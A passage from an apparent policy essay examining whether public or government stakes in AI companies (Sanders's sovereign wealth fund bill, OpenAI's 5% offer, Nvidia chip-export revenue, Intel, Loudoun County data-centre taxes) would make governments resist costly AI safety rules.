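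Critics of the Authority worry more about the mining companies than about the income states would share. The Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group, accuses the companies of putting inappropriate pressure on the Authority. In July the Authority gave the companies provisional observer status and again postponed a review of its own performance. The WWF, another conservation group, criticised both decisions. The Authority's council also extended a disputed exploration contract that month, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

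The Authority is also investigating whether some of its contractors have broken their obligations. The inquiry began largely because The Metals Company asked the United States, which never joined the treaty, for permission to mine in international waters. Two of the company's subsidiaries have taken the Authority to court. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) describes these as the first such cases before the treaty's seabed chamber. If the Authority only wanted mining income, it would have little reason to investigate the company most eager to start mining.

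Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, wants to finish the rules by the end of 2026, though she had previously said they could take several more years. Grist's *Indigenous rights, the environment, and international law* attributes the change partly to President Trump's attempt to start mining outside the treaty. The argument for moving quickly is that companies may otherwise mine under American rules, with less protection for the ocean and no share for other countries. The chief executive of The Metals Company was sceptical of her plan. Emma Wilson of the Deep Sea Conservation Coalition, which wants a moratorium, said that new rules would not bring back those who have already gone around the Authority, and that it should not join a "futile race" with them.

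The American rules come partly from the Marine Minerals Administration, which now handles both offshore leasing and safety. In August 2026 it proposed leasing seabed for mining off the Northern Mariana Islands, after more than 60,000 public comments opposed its earlier plans for the area, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). A separate process covers American companies that want to mine in international waters.

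Political rivalry and scientific uncertainty therefore explain the Authority's difficulties better than the prospect of income does. Nobody yet knows how well the Authority would enforce safety rules on a working mine. A country that supports a moratorium today is giving up money it has never received, but voting to close a mine would be harder once mining payments were part of that country's budget.

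## Should the public own part of the AI companies?

Americans have yet to receive anything from public shares in AI developers, just as members of the Seabed Authority have yet to receive any mining income. In 2026 a senator, an AI company and the president all suggested that Americans should benefit from such shares. The proposed stakes range from 5% to 50% of the companies, and some would carry full voting rights while others would probably carry none. These differences affect how much the public would lose from a costly safety rule, and whether ownership would give the public any new power to make AI safer.

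### What Senator Sanders's bill would do

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax large AI companies in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue enough new shares to give a public fund half of the total. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the think tank American Action Forum, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones. The existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The fund would also get half of any special class of shares that gives founders extra votes.

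The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, the chips inside them, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI work. The free-market think tank R Street expects the tax to cover Dell, IBM, Tesla and Nvidia as well as the leading AI developers (*The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence*).

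Sanders's tax would apply again whenever a company issued more shares, although he calls it a one-time tax. A company that sold investors $10 billion of new shares would have to give the fund another $10 billion of shares. This would make raising money much more expensive for companies such as OpenAI, which rely on investors to pay for training new models. The bill might therefore slow AI development even if the fund never cast a vote.

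A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would choose the members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve for five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. They couldn't own AI shares while in office or work for an AI company for five years afterwards.

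Each year Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value, less its running costs. The Office of Senator Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and says the yearly amount could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. But direct payments would not be guaranteed, because Congress could spend some or all of the money on health care, education, housing or the environment instead. The amount available would also rise and fall with share prices. R Street is therefore wrong that the commission would owe voters a set dividend.

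It is also unclear where the cash would come from. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive that much. OpenAI made large losses in 2024 and 2025, as R Street points out. The fund could sell shares instead, although the bill wouldn't force it to. If it sold 5% of its holdings each year, its share of each company would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 25% after 14.

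*What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, by the law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz, seems too optimistic in saying that the fund could sell shares regularly without weakening its influence. A shareholder with 47.5% of the votes would still win most disputes if the other votes were spread among many shareholders, but it could no longer be sure of blocking anything. A commission that wanted to keep its votes and still pay the public would need the companies to make large profits.

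Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"*, published on 3 December, mentions it only as legislation that Sanders has introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, though Sanders can reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's offer and President Trump's response

OpenAI began with a broader idea in April 2026, when it proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. According to the passage Thubron quotes in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, the fund could hold "diversified, long-term assets", including shares in businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it. OpenAI left policymakers and AI companies to work out where the fund's first money would come from.

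On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% too (Moon, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). A 5% stake in OpenAI was worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation of $852 billion.

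The April proposal and the July offer would give the public different interests. A fund with shares across the economy might recover some of what a safety rule cost it through the other businesses that the rule protected, while a fund that held only shares donated by AI developers would have no stake in those businesses to offset its losses.

Other companies showed less interest. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were cold towards the idea, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stayed out of the talks about shares and suggested a tax on the AI industry to pay for a "digital dividend". But Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, quotes an earlier Anthropic proposal for "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I."

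President Trump liked the idea in general terms. On 5 June he told reporters that "it almost becomes a partnership with the American public", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says his team will 'look into' US taking stake*. Vice President JD Vance said on a podcast that month that Trump favoured a sovereign wealth fund with some stake in the AI companies. Vance did not endorse Sanders's 50%, and he cited the government's shares in chipmaker Intel as a model, as Financial Express reported in *Trump open to 'Sovereign Wealth' fund for AI stakes, says JD Vance*.

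Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Semafor reported that they had not decided, and that some Republican senators disliked the whole idea. Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called it a "head-scratcher".

There was still no sign of a deal at the start of December. In late November, Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* described the 5% only as something Altman had reportedly discussed in July. The government owned stakes in 41 companies by then, but CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* names no AI developer among them. Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia but hadn't raised it with the company. Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in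 Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

### How much would each person lose from a safety rule?

Suppose a safety rule lowers the value of AI companies by 10%. If the public fund pays out 5% of its value each year, split equally among about 340 million people, each person's loss depends mostly on how much of the industry the fund owns.

| Public holding | Value | Yearly payout per person | Yearly loss per person from the rule |
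|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in Sanders's bill | $7 trillion | About $1,000 | About $100 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | About $100 | About $10 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | About $6 | About 60 cents |

Hardly anyone would oppose a safety rule to save 60 cents, but a family of four might oppose one that would cost it $400 a year, and an industry campaign against the rule could advertise that figure.

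The family might not be able to tell how much the rule had cost them, though. Under Sanders's bill, the payout depends on average share prices over a single year, and *The Shareholder's Brake* describes a 10% change in value as routine for a company like OpenAI. A payment that fell from $1,000 to $900 after Congress passed a safety rule might have fallen anyway. Opponents could also use this uncertainty to blame the rule for any bad year.

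The same 10% fall would cost the government about $210 million a year on a 5% stake in OpenAI, which is negligible in a federal budget of roughly $7 trillion, but $35 billion a year on Sanders's fund. The tobacco payments that 37 attorneys general went to court to protect came to only about $31 per resident a year. The OpenAI stake would bring in a fifth as much per person, and Sanders's fund more than 30 times as much.

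Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The public would pay nothing for the shares, so it could not lose money it had invested. But if Congress relied on the fund to pay for health care, a fall in share prices would leave a gap in that funding. People could respond to a smaller cheque by spending a little less, but a hospital that had already hired its nurses would find it harder to cut back.

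### Would a gift of shares buy lighter regulation?

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the campaign group Public Knowledge, worries that the government would become less willing to enforce safety rules if doing so reduced the value of its investment. *The Shareholder's Brake* includes her warning and adds its own example, in which a safety agency wants to delay a new model by six months. If the delay took 10% off OpenAI's value, the government's 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion on paper, and whoever managed the investment would have a reason to object.

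Others suspect that OpenAI expects something in return. The internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, suggests that Altman may think giving up 5% is worthwhile if it protects the company from regulation or leads the government to ban Chinese competitors. Nathan Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires are open to public ownership because they expect to get back more than they give up.

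Whether giving away 5% of OpenAI would benefit its owners depends on how much a safety rule would cost the company and how far the gift would lower the rule's chance of passing. Suppose a rule would cut OpenAI's value from $852 billion to $767 billion and is certain to pass without the gift. If the owners gave away 5% and the rule then failed, their remaining shares would be worth $809 billion, $42 billion more than if they had kept everything and accepted the rule. But a gift wouldn't guarantee that the rule failed. On these figures, it would be worth making only if it lowered the chance of the rule passing from 100% to about 53% or less. If the rule would cut the company's value by only 5%, the owners could at best break even by making the gift.

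Giving up 5% therefore looks like a high price for stopping one rule, but it would be a more reasonable price for ten years of goodwill that also brought government contracts. OpenAI's rivals would also benefit from lighter regulation, even if they gave nothing, which may be one reason Altman wants all of them to contribute.

Altman first suggested public shares to Trump in 2025, according to Thubron, so he can't have thought of the idea in response to the delayed release of GPT-5.6, though the timing of the offer looks suspicious at first. Days before the July report, the White House had asked OpenAI to slow the release of the model, which had reached the company's own high-risk threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI gave it to about twenty approved partners while the government reviewed it.

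Bearer-Friend and Polcz go further and call voluntary deals of this kind bribes from AI companies to Trump to stall regulation. They don't show that anyone has offered or promised such an exchange. They argue more persuasively that a company negotiating privately over how many shares to give can ask for favours, and the public may never learn what it received. A company that owes shares under a tax law has nothing to bargain with. Their own research proposed the kind of tax that Sanders adopted. As evidence that a government need not collect taxes in cash, they cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells.

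A compulsory tax would prevent that bargain, but it would not remove the motive Purser describes. Under Sanders's bill the government would own ten times as much of each company as under Altman's plan, so it would lose ten times as much when a safety rule lowered share prices.

### Could votes make up for the financial motive?

Sanders wants the public to use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions and, if necessary, to slow AI down. If this worked, public ownership could make AI safer even though it would also give the public a financial reason to want fewer rules.

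Nathan Sanders and Schneier doubt that public owners would use their votes this way. They point to the pension funds of American public employees, whose legal duty to earn money outweighs any wish to make companies behave better. But they wrote ten days before Senator Sanders published his bill, which addresses this problem. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could put these goals ahead of a company's profits, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for doing so.

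*The Shareholder's Brake* is therefore wrong that Sanders's commission would have a duty to maximise returns. Solvency is a much weaker requirement, because a company worth $500 billion can usually lose 10% of its value and still pay its debts.

The commission would have less power than Sanders suggests, because half of the votes is not a majority. Suppose a company's managers plan to release a new model, and the public's directors, who hold half of the board seats, propose another month of tests. If the private directors all vote against the proposal, it fails on a tie and the release goes ahead, unless the company's rules require the board to approve releases. The public's directors would have more power over decisions that need the board's approval, such as building a $50 billion data centre, because a tie would block them. The commission might therefore find it easier to stop a company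 from expanding than to delay a dangerous model.

The private directors might sometimes agree to a delay. The bill would protect any board decision that advanced the commission's goals, so the directors wouldn't have to fear a lawsuit from shareholders who had lost money. The American Action Forum worries that the directors would agree too readily, for fear of what the government might do to the company if they refused.

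Owning half of every developer would also make it cheaper for the commission to restrain one of them. Suppose a delay costs one developer $10 billion in value, but $6 billion of that goes to its rivals as customers switch. The fund would lose $5 billion on its shares in the first company and gain $3 billion on its shares in the others, for a net loss of $2 billion. An investor who owned half of only the first company would lose the full $5 billion. But if the rivals' models were just as dangerous, the delay would not have made anyone safer.

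For that reason the commission would often want to slow every developer at once. But the bill would forbid it to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies' behavior. Telling OpenAI and Anthropic to delay their models by the same six months could well break that rule. The American Action Forum thinks the ban would be hard to enforce, since the public's directors would pursue the same goals at every company. A commission that obeyed the ban would have to leave joint delays to Congress or regulators.

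The financial motive would probably also be strongest in Congress, because its members would have to explain a smaller payout to voters. The commissioners would own no AI shares and would never have to run for office. A careful commission might make one company safer while Congress weakened the law for all AI developers, including foreign ones and small companies in which the public had no shares.

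Politicians might put pressure on the commission too. R Street expects a president to want the companies to perform well enough to pay for the promised dividend, especially before an election. The bill gives commissioners some protection, if the courts uphold its limits on removing them. But the president and congressional leaders would still choose their replacements, and with five-year terms they could do so fairly often.

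R Street also fears that Sanders would use the fund to hold AI back. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting new data centres until Congress passed several safety laws, and R Street finds it strange that he expects $7 trillion from an industry whose growth he wants to block. These fears are compatible because control of the commission could change. One government could use the votes to try to stop AI, and a later one could use them to seek a larger dividend.

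Michael Bloomberg, the founder of the news company and a former mayor of New York, has a different objection to government control. In an article in The Korea Herald, he warns that a government with shares in AI companies could distort what their systems tell the many people who get information from them. He also expects it to favour its own companies over new competitors. Voting rights would make the danger of distortion worse, because a commission that could insist on more safety tests could also insist on friendlier answers about the president.

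Bloomberg, Nathan Sanders and Schneier would all rather fix the tax code. Sanders and Schneier also want governments to build public AI models that compete with private ones, and they offer the Swiss model Apertus as an early example. A public model would give a government some direct influence over AI without giving it a share of private profits, but it would not stop a private company from releasing something dangerous.

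Senator Sanders is seeking legal limits on AI as well as public shares in the companies. In September, he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at most intellectual tasks. Their bill would also temporarily halt work on some advanced models and require companies to get government approval before releasing others. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

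The ban would probably wipe out a large part of the $7 trillion, since much of that value depends on future models. If Congress passed the ban first, the public would receive shares already worth less, and nobody would lose a payment they were used to. If it created the fund first, Sanders would have to ask voters to each give up several hundred dollars a year for the ban.

### Shares without votes

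The Trump administration's model would leave the public with less say. When the government took about 10% of Intel in 2025, Lutnick said the stake would carry no voting or governance rights (GBH, 2025). Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect a voluntary deal with AI companies to produce the same kind of stake, or a contract for a share of revenue. They add that this administration or the next could cancel such a deal without asking the public.

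Shares of this kind would give the government a new reason to want high profits, but no new way to make the companies safer. It can already intervene without owning shares. It had no shares in OpenAI when it asked the company to slow the release of GPT-5.6, and none in Anthropic when it placed export controls on that company's latest models in June. It would keep these powers as a shareholder, but might become less willing to use them.

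With only 5% of the shares, that risk seems fairly small. The government already has a much larger claim through the profits tax, if the companies pay it in full, and the loss per citizen would be too small to notice. Trouble would most likely come from the officials in charge of the investment, who would hear about every fall in its value, or from a private understanding reached when the company gave the shares. A 50% stake without votes would be much worse, because a safety rule could cost each citizen $100 a year and the public would get none of the influence that Sanders offers in return.

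Some people want the government to own shares without votes, to keep it out of the companies' decisions. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments take small non-voting stakes in companies that benefit from public support, and put the returns into a separate fund instead of the general budget. He thinks this would help AI companies regain public trust. His proposal would address Bloomberg's fear of propaganda better than Sanders's bill does, because the government would have no directors on the board. It would do less to address Purser's argument, since Kalash counts "political cover" for the companies among the benefits, which may make it easier for them to resist a safety rule.

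Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wants the Treasury to send people money directly instead of buying or accepting shares. Payments of a fixed amount would give the public no financial stake in the companies, but also no control over them. By contrast, the government holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some of the company's decisions without taking a cut of the profits.

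## Has income from AI already changed what governments allow?

In August 2025, two American chip designers, Nvidia and AMD, agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China. The United States has restricted such sales since 2022, partly to limit China's military use of AI. These export controls are a kind of costly safety rule, because they aim to reduce a danger from AI and they lower chipmakers' profits. The deal is the closest thing yet to a real test of whether sharing in AI income makes a government resist such rules, since the government sets the export controls and earns this money only if it allows the sales.

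### How the government came to take a share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip weak enough to satisfy the earlier export rules. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter and a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and supply orders for which it no longer had buyers.

The government changed its mind in July and said it would grant licences. In August it asked for money, and President Trump told reporters that he had wanted 20% and settled for 15%. No regulation set out the arrangement. Nvidia told investors only that officials had said they expected to receive 15%, and that such a demand might expose the company to lawsuits, Capital Brief reported.

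In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and raised the government's share to 25%. He said the payment would benefit American taxpayers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved*. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed banned.

The government needed a legal way to collect the larger share, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Nvidia's supplier makes most H200s in Taiwan, so the government required the chips to pass through the United States for a security inspection, which allowed it to charge a tariff on their entry. Stocktwits' *Nvidia's China Shipments Hit New Hurdle* describes this route, citing the Wall Street Journal. The 25% tariff followed in January 2026. Axios' *Trump imposes 25% tariff on some semiconductors, including Nvidia chips* (2026) calls it largely a condition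 for sending chips to China.

That month the Commerce Department also stopped presuming it would refuse these licences and began judging applications case by case. Sales to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, and the chips needed independent testing, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

### How much money it received

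| Period | US policy on Nvidia's sales to China | Licensed sales | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | H20 needs a licence | None | None |
| August 2025 to February 2026 | H20 licences in return for 15% | About $60 million | At most $9 million |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | H200 licences with a 25% tariff | Under $890 million | Under $223 million |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | The same | $2.4 billion | About $600 million |
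| From mid-November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping | None expected | None expected |

The last column is an estimate that assumes Nvidia paid the 15% in full and customs officers applied the tariff to the final sale price. AMD's payments would raise it, and so might the tariff on the roughly 600,000 H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong in November for permission to enter mainland China. The tariff is due when a chip enters the United States, so Nvidia may have paid it on chips that never reached a Chinese customer.

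Even $600 million in a quarter is small compared with what governments already collect from Nvidia. Nvidia (2026) reported an income tax expense of $11.8 billion for the quarter to July, most of it presumably US tax. The licensed sales to China made up about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the following quarter.

But the tariff nearly tripled what the government stood to gain from each sale, if H200s are about as profitable as Nvidia's other products. Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of making its products, and pays about 16.5% of its profit in tax. Without the tariff, an extra dollar of sales to China would bring in about 12 cents of tax. If Nvidia could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers, as it says, the government would collect 25 cents from the tariff plus about 8 cents of tax on the smaller profit.

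### Did the money loosen the rule?

Trump asked for a payment in return for licences, and asked for a higher one when he allowed a better chip. He may have expected far more than the government received. HotHardware cites an estimate that Nvidia could have sold China about $23 billion of chips in a year, and 25% of that would be nearly $6 billion.

The order of events in 2025 suggests that income was not why the government relaxed its export rule. Nvidia announced in mid-July that the government would grant H20 licences, weeks before the government's 15% share of the sales revenue became public. Fortune (2025) reported that officials began issuing the licences that month, though Nvidia later dated them to August in its filings. The government may have decided to relax the rule for other reasons and then noticed that it could charge for doing so.

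Trade was one of those reasons. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the return of the H20 to a deal over Chinese magnets, which American factories need. The H200 decision followed a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, and Trump began his announcement by noting that he had told Xi. In November 2026, when reporters asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, Trump said that nobody would want to insult China just before visiting it, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

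Trade negotiations explain the decision to allow H20 sales to China better than the decision to allow H200 sales, because Beijing turned out not to want many H200s. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that, according to Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise, China had largely refused to accept the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. A concession does little to help a negotiation if the other side doesn't want it, although Trump said in December that Xi had responded positively.

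Lobbying probably mattered too. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, spent months arguing for H200 sales and had a close relationship with Trump. But Trump never agreed to Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China as well, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. His refusal is also evidence against revenue as the main motive, because Blackwell chips cost more than H200s and a government that mostly wanted money would have been keen to allow their sale.

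Huang lost his job in November 2026 over a scandal that raised fears of Chinese spying, and the government tightened its chip rules within about a week. The timing fits the lobbying explanation, but the spying fears could also have prompted the change.

The administration defended the sales by saying that older chips would keep China dependent on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said H200 sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Huang had argued that restrictions were pushing China to develop its own chips. This explanation fits the decisions best, since the government allowed older chips and withheld the newest. In November Trump suggested that China might get Blackwells in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. A 25% charge could have defeated this purpose by making American chips more expensive,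 but Nvidia bore the cost.

None of these explanations accounts for the government's share. Trump may simply have wanted the money. He may also have wanted a way to answer critics such as Matt Pottinger, his former adviser on Asia, who told Congress in January that allowing the sales was the "wrong track". Even a small payment to taxpayers makes an unpopular decision easier to defend. Money therefore probably shaped the terms of the decision more than the decision itself, though it may have made Trump more willing to move from allowing the H20 to allowing the H200.

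### The stricter rule of November 2026

If income makes a government reluctant to regulate, the reluctance should appear after the income begins. In mid-November 2026, just after its best quarter for chip tariff revenue, the government adopted a stricter rule.

Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though some companies with American ties are exempt. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless the government has already approved the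 buyer.

The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the next year. At Nvidia's current profit margin and tax rate, that would reduce its tax bill by roughly $5–8 billion. The chip tariff would raise $2.4 billion a year if every quarter matched the best one, so on this forecast the government was willing to lose much more than the tariff would raise. But Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not reduce revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips. If officials agreed with her, they did not expect the rule to reduce government revenue.

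The rule also did not restrict the taxed sales. No American tariff applies to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, even if a Chinese company rents it there. Closing that route gives Chinese companies more reason to buy licensed chips, which are subject to the 25% tariff. A government that cared only about tariff income might therefore have written much the same rule, provided it thought Beijing would let the chips in.

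The departments' positions are more telling, because each department's mission predicted its behaviour better than its income did, as with the Atomic Energy Commission. Tariff receipts go to the Treasury, yet the Treasury pushed for stricter controls. Its secretary, Scott Bessent, complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict exports of certain Nvidia chips to China. When the rule appeared, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which published that document, is part of Commerce and normally writes such rules itself. Commerce had less money at stake than the Treasury, but its job includes promoting American exports.

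Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later but didn't settle the chip dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. At the start of December, the US government had no prospect of further income from the chips. It could now withdraw the H200 licences at almost no cost to itself, so doing so wouldn't show that it can resist a financial incentive.

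### The US stake in Intel

The US government also owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which makes it the largest shareholder. It bought the stake with money that Congress had already set aside for grants to chipmakers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026). The Commerce Department runs that grant programme and also licenses chip exports, so it has both an interest in Intel's value and some power over its sales.

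The holding is worth tens of billions of dollars, which gives officials a motive to protect it. But Intel doesn't develop leading AI models, so a compulsory testing period for new models would affect it only through demand for chips. No reported decision shows officials relaxing an AI rule for Intel's benefit. The November rule tightened controls on factories that make advanced chips for other companies, a business Intel is trying to build. This is only weak evidence that the holding doesn't influence officials, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and it probably burdens Intel's foreign competitors more.

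### India and Sarvam AI

In India, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology writes the country's AI rules and also runs a programme that subsidises AI companies. The government was expected in mid-2026 to take 1–2% of one of them, the model developer Sarvam AI, in return for a subsidy. Other government departments are among the subsidised companies' customers. *The Indian government should not invest in AI companies*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, argues that once the state owns shares, every decision by the ministry would affect their value. For instance, a rule that hurt one of Sarvam's competitors would make the state's shares more valuable.

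The ministry has far more power over safety rules than most shareholders, but very little money at stake. The subsidy covered 40% of Sarvam's computing bill of about 2.5 billion rupees, or about 1 billion rupees (roughly $11 million). If the shares are worth about what the subsidy cost, a safety rule that cut Sarvam's value by 10% would cost the government about $1 million, which is too little to make any ministry give up a rule it wanted.

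Pride is a more plausible motive. India set up the programme because it wants AI companies of its own, and officials who had chosen Sarvam for support would be embarrassed if it failed, with or without the shares. A change in the ministry's conduct after it received the shares would be evidence that ownership mattered. None has come to light, though the deal is too recent for much to have happened.

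### Gulf investors

Gulf states have put much more money into AI. Kalash notes that they are building their AI industries with sovereign wealth funds, and some of that money has gone to American developers. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic.

These governments have a motive to oppose costly American safety rules but no vote on them. They would have to influence the rules in other ways, such as by using diplomacy, refusing to invest more, or offering land and electricity for data centres. They could also object to an international safety agreement. A state with a small population and a large AI portfolio would resemble Nauru in the seabed negotiations, since it would receive a large share of the profits and suffer only a small share of any worldwide harm.

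So far the United States has influenced Gulf states more than they have influenced its rules. The November rule required a licence to ship advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates, even though Abu Dhabi's investments would lose value if chip restrictions slowed American AI companies. The exception for approved buyers may reflect Emirati influence, but American companies also want to build data centres in the country, and Washington wants to keep it from turning to Chinese suppliers. The exception therefore doesn't show that Abu Dhabi's shareholdings affected the rule.

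### Counties that depend on data centres

Some local governments depend on AI more heavily than any of these states do. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, which in recent years have paid it roughly $900 million a year in taxes, about a third of its revenue. That is about $2,000 for each of its roughly 440,000 residents, compared with the $31 per resident that American states received from the tobacco settlement.

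Much of this comes from a tax on the value of the computers inside the buildings. Computers lose value quickly, so the county's income depends on companies constantly buying new ones. If a safety rule slowed purchases of AI chips enough to reduce the county's data-centre taxes by 10%, the county would lose $90 million a year, or about $200 per resident. That is twice what each American would lose in the earlier example of Senator Sanders's fund. The county would have to raise other taxes or cut services such as schools.

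Loudoun can decide where companies may build and can lobby the state government and Congress, but it can't decide how AI companies test their models. In March 2025 its elected supervisors made it harder to build data centres by ending the automatic right to put them in areas already zoned for them. Each new proposal needs a public hearing and a vote.

A county that depends on data-centre taxes was willing to restrict data centres. But existing data centres stayed open and continued to generate tax revenue, so the supervisors gave up possible growth rather than current income. The county also bears nearly all the harm its restrictions prevent, because its residents live with the noise, the power lines and the loss of land, but it would bear almost none of the harm from an AI accident on the other side of the world. Its supervisors could reasonably be strict about new buildings and still oppose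 a national rule that slowed chip purchases.

Other places have turned data centres away before coming to depend on them. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project, and St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. Like the countries that support a moratorium on seabed mining, these cities turned down income they were not yet receiving. Loudoun's decision is better evidence that a government can still regulate an industry it depends on, though only for harms that its own voters can see and hear.

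The holdings in Intel, Sarvam and the American developers give governments a motive to resist costly safety rules, but are not known to have influenced any. Loudoun's government has a strong motive because of its tax income, but little power over AI itself. Of these cases, only the chip sales involved a government relaxing a rule and being paid for it. That payment was part of the deal to relax the rule, whereas the objection to benefit-sharing concerns governments that already receive the money and must decide whether to give it up.

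## Do investors and staff of AI firms resist safety constraints?

Governments have barely begun to receive income from AI developers, but investors and employees have owned shares in them for years. If a stake in AI profits makes people resist costly safety rules, that resistance should appear first among these owners. A researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic may hold shares worth millions of dollars and work on the model that a rule would delay. That researcher also knows more than most people about what could go wrong.

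### Who owns OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that Microsoft then held about 27% of the business, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26%, and current and former employees and other investors 47%. Microsoft's share had fallen to 24% by September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). New shares have presumably diluted the other owners too.

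The change also lets the owners gain more. Under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received any profit above 100 times the value of an investor's original holding, much as under the Windfall Clause. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that the cap is gone and every owner now holds ordinary shares.

Microsoft profits from OpenAI as a supplier as well as an owner. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. This included payments for cloud computing and a share of OpenAI's sales, reportedly 20%, though neither company has confirmed the percentage. If a safety rule cut these payments by a tenth, Microsoft would lose $1 billion a quarter in revenue, in addition to any fall in the value of its OpenAI shares.

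Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Buyers in the offering paid $83 a share, and the price closed at just over $97 on the first day (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). At that closing price, the company is worth about $1.75 trillion, counting the shares promised to staff. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), but that is only about 1% of the company.

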